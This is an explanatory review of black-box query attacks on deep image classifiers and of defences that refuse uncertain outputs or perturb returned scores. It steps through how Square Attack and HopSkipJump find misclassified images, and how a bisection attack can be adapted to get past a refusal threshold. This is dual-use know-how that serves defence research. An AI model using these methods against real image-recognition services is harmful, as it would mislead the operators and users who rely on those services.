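# Whether defences against black-box query attacks work on deep image classifiers

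## How query attacks work and what it means for a classifier to refuse

In a query attack on an image classifier, the attacker searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong, using only its answers to images the attacker submits. The attacker does not need a copy of the classifier or any knowledge of how it was trained. Many companies sell image recognition as an online service, and an attacker can open an account. Customers upload a picture and receive a label, often with a probability. If the classifier is unprotected, a few dozen to a few thousand answers are often enough to find a change that is hard for a person to notice but makes the classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly.

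Some proposed defences try to disrupt the attacker's search without changing the classifier. The operator may refuse to answer when the classifier's output probability is low, or may alter the probabilities before returning them. Researchers disagree about whether these defences protect large modern networks, and about whether only a mathematical proof should count as evidence that they do.

### From an image to class probabilities

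To a computer, an image x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of them. A deep network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and ends with one number z_k for each of its K classes, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

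p_k(x) = exp(z_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

The classifier's label is the class with the largest p_k. For example, if three classes have logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the label is the first class. The formula does not ensure that a network is right nine times in ten when it gives its label a probability of 0.9.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example for an image x, which the classifier correctly labels as class y, as an image x̂ that meets three conditions: the classifier's label for x̂ is not y, the distance ‖x̂ − x‖ is at most the perturbation budget ε, and every colour value in x̂ lies between 0 and 1, so that x̂ is a valid image. What the budget allows depends on how distance is measured. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single colour value, so a budget of 0.05 lets every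 value move by about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of squared changes, and the attacker can concentrate the changes in a few pixels or spread them over all of them. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder.

### What the attacker can see

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) sorts attackers by how much of the classifier they can access. A white-box attacker has the weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output without trial and error. A score-based attacker sees all the probabilities or logits for each submitted image, while a decision-based attacker sees only the top label. A transfer attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and submits them in the hope that the target makes the same mistakes.

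Query attackers are hard to shut out with ordinary account controls. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can make millions of queries and controls many accounts and network addresses, so a ban only moves the attack to another account or address. Rate limits also help little. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, enough for 10,000 queries in under six minutes.

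A classifier that can refuse sometimes returns neither a label nor a score. If its rule for refusing is public, an attacker still learns from a refusal that no class reached the required probability.

### A score-based attack: Square Attack

Square Attack is a random search. The attacker keeps one current image, tries a random change, and keeps the change if the classifier's scores have moved the right way. The quantity to watch is the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class:

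L(x̂) = p_y(x̂) − max_{k≠y} p_k(x̂)

A positive margin means that the classifier is still right. Once it drops below zero the attacker has an adversarial example.

In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by exactly ε. Convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to such stripes. The attacker then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, chooses a random sign for each colour channel, and shifts the whole square by 2ε in that direction. A clipping step brings any value that has gone too far back within ε of the original, so nearly every pixel ends up at x + ε or x − ε and the attacker always uses the full budget. The attacker submits each new image, keeps it if the margin fell, and discards it otherwise.

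The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. At the start, each covers 5% of the image, which is about 50 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image. The attacker halves that area at the 10th, 50th, 200th and 1,000th query, and four more times by the 8,000th, when the squares are about 3 pixels wide. Squares work well because a convolutional network applies small square filters to the image, and a square patch completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

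Those figures come from 1,000 photographs and ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. The attack never failed and took a median of 11 queries. On VGG-16, an older network, the median was one query, so for most images the opening stripes alone were enough to fool it. Under an ℓ2 budget of 5, the attack took a median of 170 queries on ResNet-50 and failed on 0.7% of images.

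The attacker here checks only whether the margin fell, not by how much. Other score-based attackers use the size of the change to estimate the slope of the margin L. They try small steps in random directions u_i, average [L(x + μu_i) − L(x)]/μ · u_i for some small μ, and then move downhill. A defence that alters scores has to spoil the comparison to stop the first kind of attacker and the slope estimate to stop the second.

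### A decision-based attack: HopSkipJump

When a classifier returns only labels, the attacker cannot see the margin. Far from any class boundary, small changes to the image don't change the label, so the attacker learns nothing from them. Chen and colleagues therefore start from an image that is already misclassified but far from x. For an untargeted attack, they get this image by mixing x with random noise and raising the share of noise until the label changes. They then repeat three steps to bring the image closer to x.

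1. Bisection. Somewhere on the line between the wrong image and x the label flips. The attacker submits the midpoint, keeps the half of the line whose ends have different labels, and halves again. At ImageNet size, in the ℓ2 norm, the paper's stopping rule works out at about 26 halvings. The attacker ends up a hair's breadth on the wrong side of the boundary.

2. Estimating the direction. The attacker adds many tiny random steps u_b of equal length to the boundary image, submits each result, and records φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average of φ_b·u_b points roughly straight away from the boundary into the region of wrong labels. Chen and colleagues prove that its expected direction approaches the true gradient as the steps shrink, for a smooth classifier and an image exactly on the boundary. Since bisection never lands exactly there, they subtract the mean of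 the φ_b from each label to steady the estimate. The first round uses 100 random steps, and the t-th round uses 100·√t.

3. The jump. The attacker moves along the estimated direction by the current distance to x divided by √t, and halves the move until the label is wrong again. The next bisection starts from there.

In a test on ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs, the median ℓ2 distance between the adversarial image and the original was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. Boundary Attack, an earlier label-only method, had a median distance of 36.86 after 1,000 queries. Targeted attacks progressed much more slowly, with a median distance of 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

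Returning only labels, without scores, makes an attack longer but does not stop it. In the ℓ∞ norm, HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, reached a median distance of 0.057 after 1,000 queries and 0.017 after 5,000. Square Attack, which uses scores, got within 0.05 after a median of 11 queries. The two papers used different photographs, so the ratio between their query counts is only approximate.

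Most of HopSkipJump's queries also fall near the decision boundary. In the first round, about 100 of roughly 130 queries go to images right beside it, and the later steps of each bisection approach it. On the boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, and because all the probabilities sum to 1, neither can exceed one half.

### Budgets in practice

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) collects 29 query attacks (16 score-based and 13 decision-based) and 30 transfer attacks in one code base and tests them under common rules. The collection is a fair guide to which attacks are readily available. For query attacks on ImageNet, it allows 10,000 queries per image for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, because most targeted attacks did not produce a single adversarial example with 10,000. The perturbation budgets are 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2. Chen and colleagues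 had capped their label-only attack at 25,000 queries. Ten thousand has remained the common limit for untargeted attacks, although newer methods may need fewer. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on ImageNet with a limit of 3,500 queries, compared with 10,000 for the competing attacks.

Success also depends heavily on ε. When Zheng and colleagues let score-based attackers change each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255, the best method succeeded on 31% of images. At 32 levels, one method reached 79% and all the others reached 100%. A reported success rate is therefore hard to interpret without both the query budget and ε.

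The strongest score-based attack in the catalogue, MCG, and the strongest decision-based attack, CISA, are both hybrids. They use a substitute model to suggest where to search, and use queries to check and correct those suggestions. Square Attack is the best of the purely random searches, so it is a reasonable standard test, but defenders should expect stronger attacks.

### Refusing, and what then counts as a success

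The simplest refusal rule uses only the probabilities the network already produces. Let m(x) = max_k p_k(x) be the largest class probability, and choose a threshold τ. The classifier answers with its top class if m(x) ≥ τ and otherwise returns a refusal, written ⊥. This rule is output-probability abstention. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) calls it softmax response and traces its use in deep networks to *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted reliable predictions on ordinary images that nobody had tampered with. On ImageNet they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, that the true class was missing from the network's five best guesses in at most 2% of answered cases, while refusing about 40% of the images.

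An operator usually sets τ according to how many refusals customers will tolerate. The share of images that the classifier answers is its coverage, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) uses the term coverage-calibration for estimating the τ that gives a chosen coverage. The clean refusal rate is the share of ordinary, unattacked images that the classifier refuses, or one minus the coverage on those images. For a clean refusal rate of 5%, the operator computes m(x) on a held-out set of ordinary images and sets τ to the 5th percentile of the results.

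Blacklight, a system by Li and colleagues, also refuses queries. It compares each image with earlier submissions and rejects near-duplicates, since an attacker has to send long runs of almost identical images. It has to store past queries and does not use m(x), whereas output-probability abstention depends only on the current image.

Refusals change what an attack has to achieve. Suppose the attacker in the three-class example has pushed the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 2.6, 2.9 and 1. The probabilities are now 0.39, 0.53 and 0.08, the label is wrong, and against an ordinary classifier the attack is over. With τ = 0.7 the classifier refuses, and the attacker has to go on until some wrong class reaches 0.7. An attack on x is therefore a success only if, within the query budget, the attacker submits an image x̂ with

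‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, m(x̂) ≥ τ, and arg max_k p_k(x̂) ≠ y.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack causes an error that passes the confidence threshold. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) uses a similar measure, the confidence-thresholded robust error, which also counts only errors that pass the threshold but includes those the classifier makes without an attack.

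Every image that satisfies the definition would also be a successful attack on the same network without refusals, so adding a refusal threshold can only shrink the set of images the attacker is looking for. Only tests can show how much harder the search becomes. A classifier that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so a fair test compares models set to the same refusal rate on clean images. The definition doesn't cover attackers who would be content with a refusal, such as someone who wants a surveillance system to return no answer for a particular face. Letting the classifier refuse makes their task easier.

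### What counts as a large classifier

Most experiments use one of three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, with 3,072 numbers per image. ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and at the usual size each is about 49 times as large as a CIFAR-10 picture. In this literature, a "large" or "ImageNet-scale" classifier is typically a ResNet-50, a wide ResNet (the same design with more channels in each layer), the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, or a vision transformer such as ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. Some papers train a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, but because the images are small, the results are weaker evidence about ImageNet than a reader might assume from the network's name.

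Image size affects an attacker who sees only labels, though perhaps less than one would guess. Dividing HopSkipJump's ℓ2 distances by the square root of the number of values in the image gives a typical change per value. After 1,000 queries, this change is about 2.5 times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10. After 5,000 it is about 1.6 times as large, and after 20,000 there is almost no difference. The networks also differed (20 layers for CIFAR-10, 50 for ImageNet), but the larger images seem to have slowed the attacker more than they reduced eventual success. Architecture matters too. Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 took more queries per unit of success than ResNet-50 or VGG-19, and their plots of the decision boundaries show larger, less broken regions for the newer networks. A defence that holds on ResNet-50 has therefore been tested on one of the large networks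 that are easier to attack, and low attack success on a transformer may be partly due to the architecture rather than the defence.

### Three views of what protects a classifier

One view is that altering or withholding a classifier's outputs is enough to defend it. Query attackers see only these outputs, and the most useful ones come from images near a decision boundary, where ordinary images seldom lie. *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2022) therefore adds noise only to the scores of low-confidence images. *Closing the Gap* (2023) concludes that applying a defence to low-confidence inputs alone "might be sufficient" to obstruct the search. The most recent work in this line, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026), replaces noise with a calculated change to the probabilities. The change keeps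 the top label but points the attacker's estimated slope away from the true one, and the paper reports lower attack success on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 with no loss of accuracy. Supporters of this view disagree on how much to withhold. *Boundary Defense* warns that removing the boundary samples fails against some attacks, including a score-based random search called SimBA.

The opposing view is that the model itself must be robust, usually through adversarial training, which means training the network on adversarial examples so that fewer exist near ordinary images. Changing the model's answers to queries doesn't remove any adversarial examples, so an attacker with a better search or a good substitute model could still find them. Past results give this view some support. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier whose training method, Clean Logit Pairing, had seemed to make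 it robust. The classifier was still right on 62.4% of the images after one run of a standard white-box attack, but on only 6.1% after Square Attack, which had no access to the weights and a limit of 20,000 queries. The white-box attack had missed adversarial examples that already existed.

That episode can also support the stricter conclusion that only a proof, not a list of failed attacks, is enough evidence. A proof would have to bound the attack success rate, or the number of queries any attacker needs, under stated assumptions. *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries. It treats the decision boundary as random, since the attacker knows neither the training images nor the random choices made in training. The bound applies only to learning procedures whose boundaries are unpredictable, meaning that no single perturbation rule is likely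 to fit the errors of whichever classifier training produces. For those procedures, it covers all attackers with a limited number of queries, including those using methods not yet invented.

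## The case that refusing uncertain images stops query attacks

Output-probability abstention, the simplest of these defences, refuses an image when no class has a probability above a threshold τ. Its supporters have a good argument based on how query attacks work. HopSkipJump's queries cluster near the decision boundary, where no class has a probability above one half. With τ set above one half, the classifier would refuse the queries from which the attacker learns most. Ordinary images seldom lie near the boundary, so most customers would notice no difference.

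*Closing the Gap* argues from two propositions. The first is that ordinary images rarely get low probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, which is lowest when the true class has probability 1, so the network learns to be confident on images like those it trained on. In the paper's measurements, 90% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images had a top probability above 0.9. On ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, 80% were above 0.5. The second proposition is that a bisection between images of two classes has to enter a region of low probability. One class's probability falls along the line while the other's rises, so at some point the two are equal, and neither can be above 0.5 there.

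Both propositions are weaker than they appear. Based on the ImageNet figure, a refusal threshold of 0.5 would reject about a fifth of the photographs that this network classifies correctly. The proof of the second proposition shows that the line contains a low-probability point, but the first few queries of a bisection may land far from it. The claim in the paper's appendix that all existing query attacks rely on bisection is also wrong, because Square Attack does not.

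### What an attacker learns from a refusal

A one-dimensional example shows how much a refusing classifier actually withholds. Blend a clean image with an image of another class, and let t be the share of the second image, so that t = 0 is the clean image and t = 1 is the other one. Suppose that only these two classes matter and that the probability of the other class is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − 0.5)))

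The boundary is at t = 0.5, and k sets how steeply the probability rises there. With τ = 0.9, the classifier refuses when neither class reaches 0.9, which happens when t is within ln(9)/k of 0.5, or about 0.11 for k = 20. The classifier therefore returns the correct label up to about t = 0.39, refuses between 0.39 and 0.61, and returns the wrong label above 0.61.

The only change an attacker using bisection has to make is to treat a refusal like a correct label, as a sign that the image has not moved far enough. The classifier refuses the first query, at t = 0.5, so the attacker tries 0.75 and gets the wrong label with a probability of 0.99. At 0.625 the label is still wrong. The classifier refuses the next three queries, at 0.563, 0.594 and 0.609. After six queries the attacker knows that the far edge of the refusal band lies between 0.609 and 0.625 (its true position is 0.610). Six queries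 to a classifier that never refuses would have located the ordinary boundary with the same precision. The refusals therefore add no queries, but the resulting image is 22% further from the clean one (0.61 instead of 0.5).

HopSkipJump's second step, estimating a direction, also works at the far edge if the attacker counts a refusal as −1, like a correct label. When τ is above one half, the classifier returns a wrong label exactly when the probability of some wrong class has reached τ. The estimated direction therefore points towards images on which the classifier is more confident in its mistake. Chen and colleagues' argument for the ordinary boundary requires a smooth quantity whose sign the attacker can observe. The highest wrong-class probability minus τ meets this requirement wherever one wrong class is clearly more probable than the others.

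A refusal is thus a third possible answer, and it gives the attacker information that labels alone would not. Along the line in the example, a classifier that returns only labels changes its answer once, at 0.5. The refusing classifier changes its answer at 0.39 and again at 0.61, and the attacker can calculate k from the gap between these points. Under the definition of security in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019), the attacker receives the refusal symbol as one of the outputs and wins only with an image that the classifier neither refuses nor labels correctly.

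Unreliable answers disrupt a bisection more than refusals do. *PopSkipJump* (2021) reports that randomly changing the label on 1 query in 20 was enough to make the leading decision-based attacks fail. A single false answer can send a bisection into the wrong half of the line, and the attacker cannot tell which answer was false. A fixed refusal rule always gives the same answer to the same image, so it causes no such errors.

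Refusals hinder attackers who rely on scores more. In the example, the margin would shrink from nearly 1 to 0.8 as Square Attack approached the refusal band, and the attacker would then receive no scores until a wrong class reached 0.9. Inside the band, helpful and harmful changes both bring a refusal, so a random search has no scores to compare. This is probably the best argument for refusing. The attacker can still try changes large enough to jump over the band, or start from an image that is already misclassified and work towards the original with a label-only attack, which takes more queries. At best, then, refusals force a score-based attacker to work like a decision-based one near the boundary.

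### Why the steepness of deep networks matters

With k = 200 instead of 20, the same threshold gives a refusal band from 0.489 to 0.511, and the attacker has to go only 2.2% further. In general, the extra distance as a fraction of the distance to the boundary is 2·ln(τ/(1 − τ))/k. Raising the threshold τ increases this distance only slowly because of the logarithm. With k = 200, a threshold of 0.99 adds 4.6% and a threshold of 0.999 adds 6.9%. To get back to 22%, the operator would need a threshold within three ten-billionths of 1, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to 1.

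The extra distance stops an attack only when an image's boundary lies inside the perturbation budget ε and the far edge of the band lies outside it. If every image behaved like the example with k = 20, this would protect only images whose boundary is between 0.82ε and ε away. With k = 200, the range would be 0.98ε to ε. Many images on large networks have boundaries much closer than that. On ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance after 20,000 queries is 0.84. Adding 22% makes it 1.02, which is still well inside BlackboxBench's budget of 3.

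Overconfidence has a similar effect. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and in the example they change at a constant rate along the line. The extra distance, as a fraction of the original distance, therefore equals the log-odds of the threshold divided by the log-odds of the clean image's label. A threshold of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2. With k = 20, the clean image has a probability of 0.99995 and log-odds of 10, which gives the 22%. A clean image with a probability of 0.99 has log-odds of 4.6, so the extra distance would be 48%. Refusals therefore protect an image better when the classifier is only moderately confident about the clean version.

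However, the band can be narrow even when the classifier is only moderately confident on clean images. *Closing the Gap* assumes a curve with a noise level η, which keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1, and a separate steepness k. With η = 0.02 and k = 200, the clean image has a probability of only 0.98, but a threshold of 0.9 adds just 2.4% to the attacker's distance.

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) tested output-probability abstention on classifiers of different steepness. They trained four classifiers on MNIST handwritten digits, each with a different upper limit on how fast the output may change as the image changes, and measured the share of the input space each one refused. With the loosest limit, 300, that share rose only from zero to a tenth as the threshold went from 0.5 to 0.95, then rose sharply to the whole space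 as the threshold approached 1, so most thresholds an operator might choose had little effect. With the tightest limit, 5, the share grew almost evenly. The smoother classifiers had wider refusal regions, but they made more errors on clean digits even before they refused anything.

Recalibrating the network with temperature scaling widens the band, but it also lowers the top probability of every clean image. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a constant T, chosen so that the reported probabilities match the actual accuracy. Dividing by 10 turns k = 200 into k = 20 and makes the band ten times wider. With two classes, the recalibrated classifier refuses exactly the same images as the original would with a higher threshold τ. With many classes the match is not exact, because the scaling can change which of two images has the higher top probability.

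### Early experiments with refusing classifiers

Researchers have trained classifiers to refuse adversarial examples since at least 2017. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) added a NULL label to classifiers for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They trained the network to give this label more probability the more an image had been altered. Their attacker built adversarial examples on a substitute model and transferred them to the target. The attacker could use queries to train the substitute, but not to search for an adversarial image on the target.

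In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) train the classifier to minimise natural error plus λ times adversarial error. Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong or refuses. Adversarial error is the share of images that an attacker can alter, within the budget, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. An operator who cares more about attacks, and will accept more refusals on clean images, chooses a larger λ.

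Laidlaw and Feizi's first method starts with an adversarially trained classifier and refuses any image within a distance γ* of a decision boundary. Because the rule uses distance instead of probability, the refusal band doesn't narrow when the network's probabilities change steeply near the boundary. An attacker with budget ε can succeed only if the clean image was already on the wrong side of the boundary, or was on the correct side but less than ε − γ* from it. Calculating the distance exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so they ran an attack on every incoming image and refused if the attack could change the label within γ*. Each answer therefore takes a lot of computation, and if the built-in attack misses a nearby boundary, the classifier answers when it should have refused.

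Their second method, Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), trains one network with an additional "abstain" class. On adversarial examples, the loss is low if either the true class or the abstain class has a high probability.

Testing CARL required rewriting standard attacks, because an image the classifier refuses no longer counts as a success. Four of the six attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most increases some loss and then brings it back within the budget. In the most direct version, the loss is the highest wrong-class logit minus the larger of the true-class and abstain logits. This loss is positive exactly when the classifier answers and is wrong. Two other versions attack the true label first and the abstain class later, which helps when the refusal region lies between the clean image and the wrong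 class. The other two attacks adapt DeepFool, which approximates the boundaries as flat and steps straight to the nearest wrong class. Networks trained against one variant tended to be weak against another, so CARL's training mixed several.

The main results come from CIFAR-10 and a wide ResNet with 28 layers, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Clean images: correct | Clean images: refused | Clean images: wrong | Adversarial error |
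|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rule, γ* = 0 (never refuses) | 77.1 | 0.0 | 22.9 | 50.9 |
| Distance rule, γ* = 4/255 | 62.9 | 30.1 | 7.0 | 29.2 |
| Distance rule, γ* = 8/255 | 49.7 | 47.7 | 2.6 | 11.7 |
| CARL, first loss, λ = 1/2 | 82.1 | 3.7 | 14.2 | 55.2 |
| CARL, first loss, λ = 1 | 68.1 | 30.0 | 1.8 | 35.8 |
| CARL, second loss, λ = 1 | 52.8 | 46.5 | 0.8 | 12.1 |

Refusing clearly lowered adversarial error only once the classifiers refused about 30% of clean images. The version of CARL that refused 3.7% was no harder to attack than the adversarially trained classifier that refused none, although it was more accurate on clean images. Laidlaw and Feizi conclude that CARL is the better method because it has a lower natural error at a similar adversarial error. At about 30% refusals, though, the distance rule had the lower adversarial error (29.2% against 35.8%). This comparison is a little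 unfair to CARL, which faced all six attacks while the distance rule faced one.

The drawback was much smaller on MNIST. One CARL network refused 1.4% of clean digits and had an adversarial error of 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for the adversarially trained classifier that could not refuse. Both networks classified 98.4% of clean digits correctly.

All six attacks are white-box, so these results don't measure resistance to query attacks, which might well succeed less often. The distance rule started with adversarial training, and CARL also trained on adversarial examples, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of adding a threshold to an ordinary network.

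Later work changed how refusals are penalised. *ATRO* (2020) gives the classifier a fixed penalty c for each refusal during adversarial training and a penalty of 1 for each mistake. If c is one half or more, refusing is never better than answering, and if c is zero, the classifier can refuse everything without penalty. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) makes the penalty depend on how much the attacker changed the image. Refusing a barely altered image carries a high penalty, since a useful classifier should still recognise it.

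*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* comes closest to testing abstention based on output probabilities in an ordinary network. Each network in its experiments refused images when its confidence fell below a threshold τ, set so that it refused at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly. The attacks included Square Attack and two other query attacks, all rewritten to raise the probability of a wrong class, alongside white-box attacks. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the ordinarily trained network's error on attacked images that passed the threshold was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. An ordinary network can evidently make mistakes with enough confidence to pass a lenient threshold. However, an image counted as an error if any of the attacks succeeded, so the white-box attacks may account for many of the failures. The tests also used small images.

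### The nearest test on ImageNet

*Closing the Gap* tested the boundary argument on ImageNet, but with a classifier that never refuses. If the highest probability for an image is at least τ, the classifier answers as usual. Otherwise, it transforms the image and returns its answer for the transformed version. The researchers tried three transformations: adding random noise, cropping the image at random and enlarging the crop to full size, and JPEG compression. Only JPEG compression gives the same result every time.

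The ImageNet classifier was a calibrated ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 81%. The researchers measured attack success on 100 photographs that the undefended network classified correctly, allowing up to 40,000 queries per photograph and an ℓ2 change of up to 21. They tested the random transformations against PopSkipJump, a decision-based attack that adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random answers. They tested JPEG compression against SurFree, another decision-based attack, which uses the geometry of the decision boundary to search along it and skips estimating a direction, a step that takes many queries. They did not use SurFree against the random transformations because random answers defeat it easily.

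Against SurFree, the selective defence worked well. The table shows the results with JPEG quality set to 75 out of 100.

| Threshold τ below which the classifier compresses | Clean accuracy | SurFree's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never) | 81% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 76% | 30% |
| 1 (always) | 76% | 28% |

Compressing only the least certain images cut the attack success rate by more than half and lowered clean accuracy by one point. The drop in attack success is too large to be chance, even with only 100 photographs, and at τ = 0.3 all seven JPEG settings reduced the rate to 18–24%. Compressing every image reduced attack success less and lowered accuracy more. According to the paper, this is because a distorted image is more easily misclassified when there are 1,000 classes, which helps an attacker who will accept any wrong label.

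The PopSkipJump test on ImageNet shows very little about the defence, because the attack succeeded on only 3% of photographs even on the undefended network. HopSkipJump reached a median distance of 0.84 on a ResNet-50 with half as many queries, while the PopSkipJump test allowed a distance of 21, which is 25 times as large. The two networks had different weights, but it seems more likely that PopSkipJump was working badly in this setting than that the network was so robust. The same doubt applies less strongly to SurFree, which failed on 61% of photographs on the undefended network.

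Results on the smaller datasets are mixed. With moderate noise on every CIFAR-10 image, PopSkipJump's success rate fell from 53% to 29%, but clean accuracy fell from 95% to 82%. Adding the noise only below τ = 0.8 gave a success rate of 41% and a clean accuracy of 94%, which is half the reduction in success rate for one point of clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 91% held the same attack to a success rate of 17%, compared with 57% for the selective defence (here with random cropping) at the same accuracy. SurFree, however, succeeded less often against the selective defence (16%) than against the adversarially trained network (24%). Some of the SurFree results are erratic. On CIFAR-100, with JPEG quality 85, its success rate was 21% at τ = 0.5, then 53%, 10%, 49% and 6% as the threshold rose in steps of 0.1. Chance in a sample of 100 images accounts for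 swings of perhaps ten points either way, so something else was affecting whether the attack worked.

The best ImageNet threshold also fits poorly with the theory behind the defence. If two classes share nearly all the probability at the boundary, each has about 0.5 there, and a defence that starts below 0.3 would never switch on. For it to matter, the other 998 classes must together hold more than 40% of the probability at a tie, which would mean the two-class example describes ImageNet only roughly. Such a spread is plausible for heavily blended photographs. It would also help the case for refusal, since a threshold as low as 0.3 should turn away fewer ordinary customers than 0.5 or 0.9.

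Even a clean result here would not apply directly to refusals. In *Closing the Gap*, an attacker whose image falls below the threshold receives an ordinary-looking label that may be wrong for that image, and cannot tell it from a reliable one. A refusing classifier would show the attacker where the uncertain region begins and ends, but it would also require the final adversarial image to reach τ, which a classifier that always answers does not. Only an experiment could show whether this extra requirement outweighs the information the attacker gains. The paper also leaves out score-based attacks, which Javeri and colleagues describe as typically more query-efficient and more successful than decision-based ones, and which refusals should hinder most.

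No published study appears to have tested plain output-probability abstention on an ImageNet-scale classifier under query attack. Such a study may have escaped notice, since researchers also call the idea rejection, selective classification or a NULL class. Recent work on query attacks has focused on attackers who read scores, as do both *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and the gradient-confusion defence by Javeri and colleagues, which never refuses an image.

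## The case that altering the returned scores protects large classifiers

Researchers have tested score-altering defences on ImageNet-scale classifiers far more often than refusal rules. The basic argument for altering scores, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) give in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, is that retraining the network or changing the submitted image usually reduces accuracy, whereas changing the scores after the network has chosen its label doesn't have to. The scores are also all that a query attacker sees. An operator can't simply withhold them, because customers need to know how far to trust an answer.

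Random noise in the returned scores makes any comparison between two images unreliable, whereas a deterministic change can make the comparison wrong in a planned way every time.

### Noise on the input

Qin, Fan and colleagues proposed the simplest random defence in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), usually shortened to RND. For a submitted image x, the operator returns M(x + νv), where M is the network, v is fresh Gaussian noise with one value for each colour value in the image, and ν sets its size. With ν = 0.02, a typical colour value moves by about 5 of 255 brightness levels. An attacker who wants to know whether a step μu lowers the margin f would like to measure f(x + μu) − f(x), but now measures

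f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

If the noise moves the scores much more than the step does, the sign of this difference is nearly random. The strength of the defence therefore depends on the ratio ν/μ. An attacker can take larger steps, but they give a poorer estimate of the slope. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of NES and Bandit, two attacks that estimate slopes, from about 5% to 23% and 26% respectively.

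RND protected well against some attacks but poorly against Square Attack, which matters most. Qin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and up to 10,000 queries, and let each attacker tune the step size and average up to ten answers per image. With ν = 0.02, the success rate fell from 98% to 46% for Bandit and from 97% to 69% for SignHunter, which flips the signs of blocks of the perturbation and keeps the flips that help. Square Attack still succeeded on 90% of the images, compared with 100% on the undefended network. Clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 73.0%. Training the network further on noisy images allowed more noise (ν = 0.05), but Square Attack still succeeded on 85%. Adding the noise to an adversarially trained network gave the best result, cutting Square Attack's success rate from 84% to 61% and clean accuracy from 61.6% to 58.2%.

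Randomly resizing, padding or cropping each image works on the same principle, and *Closing the Gap* used random cropping on low-confidence images. All of these methods make the label random too, so customers sometimes get a wrong answer for an image that the network would have classified correctly. The scores also become slightly less reliable, which is usually measured by the expected calibration error, the average gap between the confidence a classifier reports and how often it is right. Chen and colleagues tested RND on two large ImageNet networks and found that it raised this error from 5.4% to 5.8% on one and from 8.4% to 8.9% on the other.

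### Noise inside the network and on the logits

Later defences moved the randomness closer to the output. Hung-Quang and colleagues (2024) add noise to the network's internal features. The classifier returns g(h(x) + σv), where h(x) is the output of one of the later layers, σv is the noise and g is the rest of the network. The noise that gets through g blurs the score differences the attacker sees. The right σ varies widely between networks. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, had to search for it separately for each one, and settled on 0.35 for VGG-16 and 3 for ResNet-50.

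Their own defence, RLS, multiplies all the logits by one random number, drawn afresh for every query:

z′ = m·z, with m drawn uniformly between a and b

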